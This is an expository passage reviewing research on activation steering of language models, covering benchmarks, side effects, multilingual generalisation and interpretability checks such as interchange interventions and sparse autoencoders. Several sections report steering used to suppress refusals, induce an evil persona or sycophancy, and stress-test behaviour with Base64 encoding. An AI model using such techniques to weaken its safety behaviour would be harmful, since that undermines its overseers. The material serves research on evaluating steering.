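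Wang and colleagues call these behavioural results preliminary, partly because they had to choose the contrasting words by hand. GPT-4o wrote the clues and the unrelated prompts and scored the replies. Three people checked its scores, but only on the unfinished sentences. The paper doesn't explain how CAA's layer and strength were chosen, and better tuning might have made CAA more selective.

Bedtime stories are also very different from harmful requests, so even a crude vector might not affect them. A harder test would use near misses, which resemble the target prompts but call for a different response. For refusal, one could ask how to kill a frozen computer process. For empathy, one could use the message about the passed exam, which mentions a hospital and an exam but calls for congratulations.

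### New inputs and new languages

A vector can also fail on prompts that do call for the behaviour. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues found that a vector's effect varied between inputs and reversed on some of them, and that some vectors relied on spurious features. If the desired answer in the training pairs is usually "A", for example, the vector may make the model favour the letter A, which would raise the score on questions with the same bias without changing the behaviour. Braun and colleagues later measured similar reversals on about a third of prompts.

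Yang and colleagues tested generalisation more broadly in SteerScope, a suite of 15 metrics that they applied to 23 methods on the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. One metric measures how clearly the concept appears in the response (efficacy). Eleven measure side effects, one measures how well steering carries over to other languages, and two measure how much a method depends on its training data. The methods include simple vectors, learned vectors, HyperSteer and FLAS, along with two kinds of prompting and two kinds of retraining for comparison.

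The language test used 50 concepts and the same 20 instructions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Each steered model used the strength chosen for English in all five languages. The table shows results for the 2B model. Gains and losses are differences from the unsteered model in the same language, on scales from 0 to 2. "Other" is the average of the four languages other than English.

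| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other | Fluency loss, English | Fluency loss, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | 0.957 | 1.029 | 0.111 | 0.197 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| HyperSteer | 0.793 | 0.800 | 0.343 | 0.721 | 0.156 | 0.446 |
| FLAS | 1.061 | 0.465 | 0.671 | 0.572 | 0.146 | 0.281 |
| Difference of means | 0.314 | 0.309 | 0.265 | 0.606 | 0.260 | 0.578 |

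Outside English, FLAS lost more than half of its effect on the concept. HyperSteer expressed the concept as strongly as it did in English, but its replies were much less relevant to the user's request. If the same happened with empathy, a student writing in Spanish about an exam might get little extra support from FLAS. HyperSteer might give her plenty of sympathetic language but hardly mention the exam. Measuring only efficacy would reveal FLAS's failure but not HyperSteer's, which is closer to shallow steering.

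A combined score would hide this difference. Yang and colleagues also report that, outside English, FLAS kept 43% of its gain in the overall AxBench score and HyperSteer kept 57%, which makes their losses look similar.

FLAS failed much less severely on the 9B model, where its concept gain fell only from 1.150 to 1.011. Its relevance loss rose from 0.412 to 0.708, so on this model it failed more like HyperSteer, whose relevance loss rose from 0.442 to 0.820. The strength setting may explain part of the difference between the models, because FLAS ran with a flow time of 2.5, which is beyond its training range, on the 2B model and 2 on the 9B model.

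The test covers new prompts and languages but not new goals, because HyperSteer and FLAS had already been trained on every description in it. A system that handles a familiar description in Korean may still misinterpret a new one, even in English.

GPT-4o-mini was the only judge of efficacy, and it also rated relevance and fluency. Yang and colleagues justify this with a check from the AxBench paper, in which five people each rated 30 steered responses. The average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.57, and the judge's correlation with people was 0.58. The judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, but neither agreement was strong. The check used AxBench's own prompts, so it doesn't show how well the judge rates Korean replies. A general weakness of the judge in other languages is unlikely to explain FLAS's drop, though, since most other methods kept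 their concept scores. The ratings also don't cover whether a reply is in the user's language, so a fluent English answer to a Korean question could get full marks.

Yang and colleagues also tested the methods with little training data. They gave each method 24 labelled examples per description, about as many as an automated system might write for itself, and repeated the training with five different samples. On the 2B model, HyperSteer raised the overall AxBench score by 0.25 on average, while FLAS raised it by only 0.05. For a typical concept, FLAS's gain varied between samples by about as much as the average gain.

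### Efficacy measured against side effects

Nine of SteerScope's eleven side-effect metrics come from existing tests of language understanding, general knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, social bias, truthfulness, and responses to harmful and harmless requests. The other two are the judge's ratings of relevance and fluency. For each metric, Yang and colleagues calculate how much worse the steered model did than the unsteered one and divide this by the metric's range. The composite side effect is the average of these results.

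For example, if the relevance rating falls from 1.8 to 1.0 out of 2 and nothing else changes, the loss on that metric is 0.8/2 = 0.4, but the composite is only 0.4/11 ≈ 0.036. The composite can therefore be small even when the loss on one metric is severe, and an improvement on one metric can cancel a loss on another.

On both Gemma models, no activation steering method beat tailored prompting on efficacy without a larger composite side effect. A-PSR, which learns a direction at every layer and varies its strength from token to token, raised the concept rating by 1.20 on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model. Its composite side effects were 0.11 and 0.12, meaning that the eleven metrics fell by an average of 11% and 12% of their ranges. For most methods with adjustable strength, efficacy and side effects rose together.

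This result doesn't depend much on weighting all eleven metrics equally. Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights, and in more than 99.8% of them no other method beat tailored prompting on both efficacy and side effects. When they concentrated the weight on a few metrics, the share fell to 89% on the 2B model and 92% on the 9B model. An operator who cares mainly about one or two capabilities may therefore find a steering method that suits them better than tailored prompting.

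Despite this result, an operator might accept the drawbacks of steering instead of using tailored prompting, because several steering methods express the concept more strongly. The comparison could also be different for a goal about how the model treats people, since most AxBench concepts aren't about that.

### Changes in other safety behaviours

Steering can also affect how a model treats users. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) measured this in *SteeringSafety*, using 18 datasets grouped into nine areas. They applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Each intervention aimed to suppress refusals, reduce one of two kinds of hallucination, or reduce one of two kinds of bias. They then tested the steered model in all the other areas.

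They define effectiveness as the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves. If the unsteered model scores y and the steered model scores y′, it is

(y′ − y)/(1 − y),

averaged over the target datasets. A rise from 0.8 to 0.9 gives 0.5 because it closes half of the remaining gap.

They call changes in the other areas entanglement and measure them with

√[(1/n) Σ(yᵢ′ − yᵢ)²],

where n is the number of other datasets. If four datasets change by +0.1, −0.3, 0 and 0, the entanglement is √(0.10/4) ≈ 0.16. Squaring removes the signs, so an improvement counts as much as an equal decline. The measure shows how far an intervention spreads, but not whether it does harm.

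Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and needlessly prolonging a conversation, changed the most, along with moral and political judgments. For both groups, entanglement was above 10% on Llama and about 5% on the other two models. The worst decline in a social behaviour was 76%. Suppressing refusals lowered scores on commonsense morality by up to 26%, though the effect in Qwen was negligible. Steering against hallucination moved political answers as much as 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another, so the direction of the shift in one model doesn't predict the direction in another.

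Siu and colleagues' results are a reason to check a supportive model for sycophancy, although they did not steer toward empathy. Suppose the student writes that her tutor must hate her. A sycophantic model would agree, and a judge scoring replies for validation might reward it. A better reply would acknowledge how the refusal felt without agreeing with her guess about the tutor.

Reasoning seemed safe, with entanglement below 2% in every case. This is surprising given how much Auto Steer lowered accuracy on exam questions. Entanglement may have been low because Siu and colleagues rejected any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions, which would remove many of the strong interventions most likely to damage reasoning. When they dropped this filter, entanglement often more than doubled for interventions on refusal and hallucination.

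They also tried conditional steering, which intervenes only when the activations for a prompt are similar enough to a reference vector. It usually caused less entanglement than steering on every prompt and was about as effective. It worked less well for bias because the bias questions resembled ordinary instructions, so the intervention often ran when it shouldn't have. Some side effects also remained. For example, steering Llama against one kind of hallucination still made it more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests.

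### One strength for every condition

Operators can't choose a new steering strength for every prompt. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, therefore choose one strength for each method on separate data and keep it fixed. They tested four ways of building a vector on multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as refusal and hallucination. An intervention has to pass three gates:

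| Gate | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Control | The target answer's average probability is at least 0.70 and has risen by at least 0.15 |
| Capability | Accuracy on four general benchmarks falls by no more than 0.02 |
| Robustness | Under the worst stress test, the target answer keeps at least 80% of its probability |

The control gate also requires accuracy to rise by at least 0.05 and variance to be low. The stress tests include adding a role to the prompt, relabelling the answers (A) and (B) as (1) and (2), translating the questions into Chinese, and encoding them in Base64, which turns text into an unreadable string of letters and digits.

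The main comparison used the refusal questions to test two methods on each of four models. All eight combinations failed the control gate, four passed the capability gate, and one passed the robustness gate. Ding and colleagues conclude that clean results often overstate how reliable steering is in practice.

The failures of control are less serious than they sound. Steering raised the target probability in all eight combinations, though by only 0.03 to 0.04 on Qwen. In six combinations the increase was less than 0.15, but those models already chose the refusal answer with a probability of at least 0.62 before steering. In the other two, both on Gemma-7B, the probability rose by 0.16 and 0.22 but ended below 0.70.

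The robustness results have a bigger problem, which is clear from the probabilities for CAA:

| Model | No steering | CAA | CAA with Base64 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 66% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 76% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 83% |

With two possible answers, a model that couldn't read the encoded question at all would be expected to give a probability near 0.5. The share of the original probability kept leaves out the unsteered model's results on the same encoded questions, so it can't distinguish a failure of steering from a failure to decode. It also favours weak steering. Gemma-7B passed because its probability started at only 0.58, so it still kept over 80% of that after falling to about chance.

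Relabelling the answers is a fairer test because it leaves the question readable. On the hallucination questions, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave the target answer a probability of 0.59 without steering. A vector from a trained linear classifier raised this to 0.83, but only to 0.68 when the answers were labelled (1) and (2) instead of with letters. If the new labels did not change the unsteered probability, they removed more than half of the vector's effect. This would be consistent with the vector depending partly on the answer letters, a spurious feature of the kind Tan and colleagues warned about.

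Some stress tests change the task. The added role gives the model the new information that it is taking part in an evaluation of steering vectors. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, adding this role raised the probability of the refusal answer under CAA from 0.75 to 0.86. Another test instructs the model to follow a rule that may conflict with the steered behaviour, and counts the behaviour as robust if it continues.

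When the goal is empathy, that kind of robustness could be a failure. If the student writes "Please don't comfort me, just tell me who to email", a supportive assistant should mostly do as she asks. A vector that kept producing condolences would be robust in the benchmark's sense but would not help the assistant support her.

### From a general aim to an exact phrase

Goals vary in how specific they are, from a supportive tone, to a question about the user's circumstances, to a particular phrase. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark with three such levels of detail. It covers personality, sentiment and language features, with eight concepts for each combination of feature type and level. In one example, the general goal is to express autonomy, the more specific goal is to express it through self-directed choices, and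 the most specific goal is to include the word "self-authored".

SteerEval's questions suit the behaviour better than AxBench's general instructions do. A language model wrote questions meant to bring out each concept, then reworded them so that they didn't reveal the concept. Annotators checked the data. GPT-4.1-mini rated responses from 0 to 4 on the concept, instruction following and fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of these ratings.

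The table shows overall scores averaged across the three domains and three models (Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B). RePS is a vector trained so that responses showing the concept become more likely than responses without it.

| Method | General aim | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Difference of means | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
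| RePS | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

In Xu and colleagues' tests, the difference-of-means vector did about equally well on the general aim and the manner of expression, but failed almost completely when it had to produce exact wording. They describe control as degrading at finer levels, but for this vector it degraded only at exact wording. Prompting did well at every level, presumably because the model could copy the required wording from the prompt.

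A required phrase is a surface sign, and a vector could change how a model treats people without ever making it write "self-authored", so failure on exact wording doesn't show that the steering is shallow. The manner of expression is more relevant to the student. "Show support by asking about the person's circumstances" is a goal at that level, and the benchmark gives some reason to think that activation steering can handle such goals. But the model might ask a stock question such as "How are you coping?" in every conversation. The judge could reasonably count that as asking about her circumstances, even though it ignores everything she has already explained.

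Xu and colleagues tested single messages with one concept at a time, and they caution that the judge may give too much or too little credit for detailed requirements. A supportive assistant also has to remember in its third reply what the student said in her first message, and single-message tests can't measure this.

### Side effects do not measure depth

An intervention can produce the intended behaviour and still damage something unrelated. Suppose a vector makes the model ask whether the tutor knew about the student's father but lowers the model's mathematics score by five points. The lower score is a real drawback, and perhaps a reason not to use the vector, but it doesn't make the question any less useful. Side effects are therefore a separate problem from shallowness, which is a failure to change the target behaviour properly.

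Steering can also have beneficial side effects. Yang and colleagues found that weakly steering Gemma-2-2B toward some concepts raised its accuracy on general-knowledge questions. When they reversed the direction, the gain disappeared or became a loss. The concept's direction therefore seems to have affected performance on those questions, but the change in accuracy is little evidence of how well the steered model expressed the concept.

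The goal itself can cause part of a measured loss of relevance. SteerScope generates its training data with the AxBench template, which prioritises the concept over coherence, so training on those responses causes some loss of relevance. Even tailored prompting lost some relevance, because its instructions set the same priority.

An absence of side effects doesn't show that an intervention works, because one that does very little will also have few side effects. In English on the 2B model, AUSteer, one of the methods in SteerScope, reduced relevance by only 0.003 points and fluency by 0.022, but its concept gain was −0.008, so it had no useful effect.

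Shallow steering can also be free of side effects. For example, a conditional version of the condolence vector could intervene only when a message describes distress. It would not affect exam questions, tax forms or bias tests, and its condolences would be fluent and loosely relevant. It could pass a specificity test and all eleven of SteerScope's side-effect metrics, yet give the student the same reply whether or not her tutor had moved the exam. A tester would have to compare those two replies to catch this, since either could score well by itself.

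## Checking how the intervention works inside the model

Two vectors can produce equally good replies on every tested prompt and still work differently inside the model, in ways that show only on untested prompts. Researchers with access to the activations may find the difference sooner, or at least work out which prompts to try next. They can't learn from the activations what the user meant by "empathetic", so they still need to test the output.

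### States that no prompt produces

If a steering vector put the model in the same state as a good prompt would, a developer could expect the steered model to behave like the prompted one. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that such a prompt almost never exists.

Prompts are strings of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so someone could in principle list them all. Each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and token, so the activations that prompts can produce also form a list of points in a continuous space. Adding a random vector to one of these points has zero probability of landing exactly on another.

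Researchers compute real steering vectors from the model's own activations, so the vectors aren't random. For a steered prompt and any candidate prompt, let g(Θ) be the squared distance between the steered activation and the candidate's ordinary activation, where Θ is the model's weights. The proof assumes that the model uses smooth components such as the GELU function, which make g real-analytic, meaning that a Taylor series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights where g is above zero. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of producing an exact match, and an earlier result suggests that ordinary training preserves this kind of property, so the same holds for a trained model. The proof also assumes that the examples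 used to compute the vector vary in length and wording. Even if someone designs a vector to match a natural activation at one token, it will almost surely fail to match at the next.

The theorem covers only exact matches. Suppose the natural states were all the numbers with two decimal places. Adding 0.003 to 0.41 gives 0.413, which isn't a natural state but is only 0.003 away from one. Mishra and colleagues leave such near matches to future work. In exact arithmetic, the theorem applies even to a vector too weak to change a single word of the output, so it can't be used to tell good interventions from bad ones.

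In their experiments, they steered three small chat models, either to stop refusing or to adopt an evil persona, on ten prompts each. A search algorithm tried every token in the vocabulary at each position to find the one that reproduced the activation. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations but failed at the first token for every steered one. When it had to choose the nearest token each time, it usually rebuilt the original prompt, which produced the unsteered reply. Steering had moved the activations away from the original prompt without bringing them close to another prompt of the same length. However, the search could not consider the most obvious candidate, the same question with an instruction in front.

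In longer prompts, Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before the test question. With 32 or more examples, the model often complied, as the steered model did, yet its activations were farther from the steered ones than they had been with no examples. Prompting and steering therefore produced similar behaviour from different activations. The distance may exaggerate the difference, though, because 64 added dialogues change an activation in many ways unrelated to refusal.

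If an intervention puts the model in a state that no prompt produces, that is mainly a reason to test the intervention more. The later layers learned to process activations that come from text, so tests of the prompted model are a less reliable guide to how those layers will process other activations. An unusual state isn't evidence of wrong behaviour, because a reply that helps the student is just as helpful if no prompt could have produced the activations behind it. Shallow steering doesn't require an unusual state either. For example, a prompt that asks for condolences will produce stock condolences from natural activations.

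### Steering that imitates a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how closely steering can approach the effect of a prompt. They took a response that a model had written under an instruction and ran the model on that same response with and without the instruction. At response token i, the prompt's effect is

Δᵢ = hᵢ(with instruction) − hᵢ(without instruction).

Prompting then also adds to the activations, but what it adds can differ at every token, whereas a fixed steering vector adds the same amount at each one. Prompting Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic had a strong effect at some tokens and close to none at others.

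To measure how well steering imitates the prompt, they divide the size of the error by the size of the prompt's effect:

‖Δᵢ − sᵢ‖ / ‖Δᵢ‖,

where sᵢ is the change that steering causes. A perfect imitation gives 0, and no steering at all gives 1. Suppose the prompt changes one activation by (4, 0) and the next by (0.5, 0). A constant vector of (2, 0) points the right way and is about the right size on average, but its errors are 0.5 and 3. Their average is 1.75, so by this measure the vector is a worse imitation than doing nothing.

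Heyman and Vandeputte therefore let the strength depend on the activation:

hᵢ + αλ(hᵢ)v, with λ(h) = max(0, w · h + c).

If w = (1, 0) and c = −1, the intervention adds 2αv to an activation of (3, 2) and nothing to (0.5, 4). w, c and v are trained to minimise the squared difference between the steered and prompted activations, using only responses in which a judge found that the prompt had worked. The table compares three ways of steering a single layer toward evil, sycophancy and hallucination. It gives the average trait score out of 100 at the strength where coherence is 80.

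| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength, difference of means | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Fixed strength, trained to imitate the prompt | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 |
| Strength varies by token, trained to imitate the prompt | 91.1 | 98.8 | 83.3 |

On both Llama models, most of the improvement came from training the vector to imitate the prompt, and varying the strength added less. On Qwen, only varying the strength helped.

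A-PSR, one of the methods in the SteerScope tests, acts at every layer. On sycophancy, its error relative to the prompt it imitates was lower from layer 10 onwards than the error between two differently worded prompts for the same trait, so requiring an exact match is needlessly strict. Single-layer methods had errors above 1 where they intervened, but the errors fell below 1 in later layers, apparently because the model redistributes some of the change by itself.

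Matching activations more closely didn't always improve behaviour. On formatting instructions, all four models tested complied less often with A-PSR trained to match activations than with prompting. Training A-PSR instead to make the desired response more probable raised compliance on all four. For several types of instruction, training to match activations barely reduced the error, so one direction per layer may be too simple to represent them. Some instructions also specify a number of sections, and a vector trained for the general instruction can't supply that number.

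A system that imitates a prompt also reproduces the prompt's faults. If "be empathetic and supportive" leads the model to write stock condolences, and the judge accepts them, a perfect imitation will write them too. Imitating the prompt on the training responses also doesn't guarantee similar results elsewhere. On AxBench with the 2B Gemma model, A-PSR scored 0.871 against 0.731 for prompting because it expressed the concept more strongly, but its answers were noticeably less relevant.

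### Do prompting and steering change the same beliefs?

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, argue that the two methods have more in common than their activations suggest. In their account, a model has a degree of belief in a concept, such as a persona it might adopt. Steering shifts the prior odds of that concept, and examples in the prompt add evidence for it. With N examples and steering strength α,

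log odds = b + aα + γNᵏ,

where b is the starting point, a and γ set the size of the two effects, and k is below 1 because each further example adds less. Let b = −4, a = 2, γ = 1 and k = 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 16 examples to reach even odds, since −4 + √16 = 0. With α = 1, it needs only four.

They tested this on five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism, by asking Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements. "Prompting" here means up to 128 example questions answered in character, not an instruction such as "be empathetic". After fitting the four constants for each persona, they predicted the probability of an in-character answer at steering strengths left out of the fit. The predictions correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98 on average. The formula breaks down at high strengths, and in some models, such as phi-4-mini, steering had no clear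 effect to predict.

Mishra and colleagues object that there may be no set of examples that reproduces the steered state. They are right, but the objection is partial, because the formula only requires steering and examples to have matching effects on a single quantity. For example, if the model's belief depended only on the first number in its activation, (3, 0) and (3, 5) would be different states but produce the same belief.

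The good fit doesn't establish a shared belief inside the model either, because two unrelated mechanisms that each added to the log odds of "Yes" would follow the same formula. The measure also resembles the questionnaires that Kocielnik and colleagues used. In their work, steering changed how models described themselves but not how they played. Two models with the same odds of claiming to be supportive could treat the student very differently.

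### Testing cause and isolation

A more direct test is to change one piece of information inside the model and check that the output changes only as expected. In an interchange intervention, researchers run the model on two prompts and copy part of an activation from one run into the other. For example, if they copy the part that encodes the country from a prompt about Paris into the run on "Vienna is in", the model should answer "France". The same change should not affect its answers to other questions, such as which language is spoken in Vienna.

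Finding the right part normally requires a search over tokens and directions. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, trained a hypernetwork to do this from a description such as "the country of a city". It reads the description along with the model's activations on both prompts, chooses which tokens to pair, and generates a matrix R whose rows are the directions to copy. The activation h then becomes

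h + Rᵀ(Rh′ − Rh),

where h′ is the activation from the other prompt. This replaces h's components along the chosen directions and leaves the rest alone.

RAVEL is a benchmark of facts about entities such as cities and Nobel laureates. It scores interventions on cause, the share of attempts that change the targeted attribute, and isolation, the share that leave another attribute unchanged. The overall score is the average of the two. The table gives results on Llama3-8B across five types of entity. MDAS, the previous best method, always intervenes on the entity's last token.

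| Method | Cause | Isolation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDAS | 64.4 | 87.4 | 76.0 |
| HyperDAS, one network per type | 72.5 | 96.8 | 84.7 |
| HyperDAS, one symmetric network for all types | 12.0 | 97.6 | 54.8 |

More of HyperDAS's lead came from its isolation score than from its cause score. For occupations, it changed the targeted attribute only half the time. An intervention that did nothing would score 50 overall, so the network in the last row, which scored 54.8, hardly works. Reporting the two scores separately keeps readers from mistaking that result for moderate success.

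Sun and colleagues worry that a method this powerful may inject information into the model instead of finding what is already there. For example, if the hypernetwork had access to which attribute the question asked about, it could intervene when that attribute was the target and otherwise do nothing. It would then pass both tests without separating one attribute from another. To prevent this, they hide that part of the prompt from the hypernetwork.

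During training, HyperDAS can also blend activations from several tokens, which gives it more freedom to construct a useful state. In one comparison, three versions with different penalties on blending all scored about 94% when blending was allowed, but only the version with a moderate penalty still worked when they had to pair single tokens. The best version usually reads a city's attributes from the last token of its name but writes them to the second-last. This is suspicious because reading and writing should use the same place if the method has simply found where the model stores the attribute. A symmetric version, which has to treat both prompts alike, scored 76.9.

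RAVEL works because each fact has a known answer. A similar test for the student could take the part of the activation that represents the tutor's decision in the message where the tutor refused to move the exam, and copy it into the activation for the message where the tutor agreed. If the steered model uses the tutor's decision, its reply should switch to advice about deferral but still mention her father. If the vector only produces condolences, the reply would hardly change.

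### The subspace illusion

Even an intervention that changes the output exactly as intended may not act through the mechanism the model normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units and computes

h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The signal travels through h₃. The first unit varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected to the output but is always 0.

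Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and copies in a value from a run on 5. Copying h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output of 5. Copying along the direction (1, 1, 0) instead gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 5, since 2·2 + 1 = 5. This second intervention takes the difference between the inputs from h₁ and adds half of it to h₂, which is normally inactive. Someone who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the first two units carry the signal.

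Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. They used unfinished sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John then hands some milk to someone, which the model should complete with "Mary". They trained a direction in the hidden units of one layer to make the model prefer "John", then removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero. They did the same for a direction in the residual stream. The table shows how much each intervention reduced the model's preference for the correct name, with 100% meaning that no preference remained.

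| Intervention | Hidden units | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Full direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

If the model uses a direction, removing the part of it that can't affect the output should barely change the direction's effect. This was true in the residual stream, but in the hidden units most of the effect disappeared. Copying the hidden units' whole activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing that layer's weights with random numbers, which is strong evidence that the effect doesn't depend on anything the layer has learned.

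Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They see these cases as facts about how networks represent information, and they show that the toy network's genuine direction, (0, 0, 1), fails the same test. Removing its ignored part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and copying along this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

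That result depends on keeping the shortened vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues specify copying along the whole line the vector spans, which amounts to rescaling it to length 1, and the output is then 5. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after the same rescaling, because with a single output, the part that remains always points along the output weights, whichever direction the researcher started with. The toy network therefore illustrates the problem well but can't show whether the test detects it.

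The reply is stronger on the evidence from real models. The direction in the hidden units reduced the preference for the correct name by 46.7% but changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues' paper responds to this kind of objection by noting that several components usually share a signal, so a large shift from one of them still matters. Wu and colleagues also criticise an experiment on factual recall because it trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and such a direction probably wouldn't generalise.

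Additive steering doesn't copy values between prompts, so it can't reproduce this effect exactly, but it can still act through a dormant path. Adding 2 to h₂ raises the toy network's output by 4, although h₂ plays no part in the network's normal operation. That may be fine for an operator who only wants a higher output, but it doesn't show that h₂ is how the network represents x. Similarly, a vector that makes a model sound empathetic may not be how the model represents empathy.

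### Measuring a vector's effects with SAE features

Running a steering vector through an SAE, which splits activations into labelled features, is a misleading way to find out what the vector contains. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) decomposed a corrigibility vector for Gemma 2 2B and, for comparison, a vector of zeros. Most of the steering vector's apparent content came from the SAE itself. The strongest feature had a value of 95.04 for the steering vector and 89.06 for the zeros, and the second strongest had 36.34 and 35.94.

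An SAE can misrepresent a steering vector. Ordinary activations share a large constant component, which the SAE's encoder offsets by adding fixed amounts. Subtracting one set of activations from another removes that component from the steering vector, but the encoder still adds its offsets. Making the vector longer doesn't restore the component. The SAE also can't give a feature a negative value, even though steering often works partly by suppressing features. In this case, 51.2% of the features active on the contrastive pairs were stronger on the uncorrigible side. A natural language autoencoder may have similar trouble with steered activations, since it was also trained on ordinary ones.

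Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, avoid the problem by measuring the text that steering produces. They generate text with and without the vector, run both sets of text back through the model and the SAE, and subtract the average feature values:

effect = average features (steered text) − average features (unsteered text).

The SAE now receives the kind of activation it was built for. In one case, steering with a feature that responds to months following a day, as in "1st of January", mostly raised features for the digits of years. The feature's label described the text that activates it, but steering with it affected what comes next.

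They then measured the effects of 50,000 vectors and fitted a linear function that predicts the effects of a new one. Their method, SAE-Targeted Steering, uses this function to build a vector that raises a chosen feature, and subtracts a direction linked to the changes that steering tends to cause with any vector. On nine topics, GPT-4o-mini rated the text from 0 to 1 for topic and for coherence, and the score was the product of the two ratings. SAE-Targeted Steering averaged 0.360 at its best strength, compared with 0.217 for a difference of means and 0.129 for steering directly with an SAE feature. On the London topic, the scores were 0.538, 0.048 and 0.006, in the same order.

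These were short continuations of "I think" by a model with no training as an assistant, so they are weak evidence about conversations. The method also can't target a behaviour that has no feature in the SAE. It could still be useful for measuring the effects of empathy vectors. One vector might mainly raise features for condolence and another features for questions about a person's situation, even if a judge gave both the same score. The measurement describes the output in more detail than the score does, but it doesn't show how the steered model computed that output.

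*Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) later used similar information to refine existing vectors. The method starts with a difference-of-means vector, subtracts features judged spurious from their explanations, and adds features whose explanations match the goal. This could remove an unwanted topic, such as hospitals, from a vector for supportiveness. The method relies on the explanations being right, and the month feature shows how they can mislead.

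### When a check becomes part of the goal

Each of these checks can exclude a particular kind of failure, but none of them excludes shallow steering in general.

| Check | What a good result helps rule out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from prompted activations | The vector acts very differently from the prompt | The prompt itself produces stock condolences |
| Cause and isolation | The intervention has no effect on the target, or also changes the other attributes tested | The intervention may create a path the model doesn't normally use |
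| Removing the ignored part of a direction | The effect depends on a part that can't reach the output | The direction may represent tone when the user wanted attention to the facts |
| SAE features of the output | The text has shifted toward an unwanted topic that the SAE can detect | The SAE may have no feature for the behaviour |

A good result on an internal check is informative only if the system didn't use that check to select interventions. Suppose a developer finds that a feature labelled "asks about someone's circumstances" is more active during helpful replies, and tells the system to keep only vectors that increase its activation. The system may choose a vector that adds "How are you coping?" to every reply. The feature was evidence of the intended behaviour before the search, but selecting for it turns it into another proxy.

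HyperDAS came close to this problem, because its blended activations satisfied the training objective and failed only when Sun and colleagues imposed a stricter rule. SAE-Targeted Steering reports that, at strengths well above the best one, the vector for London produced text only about the city's fashion shows and art exhibitions. A check on the topic alone would have missed this loss of variety, because the text was still about London. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping at least one check out of the search and using it only on the vector they finally choose. If they reject that vector and search again until one passes, they are optimising against that check as well.
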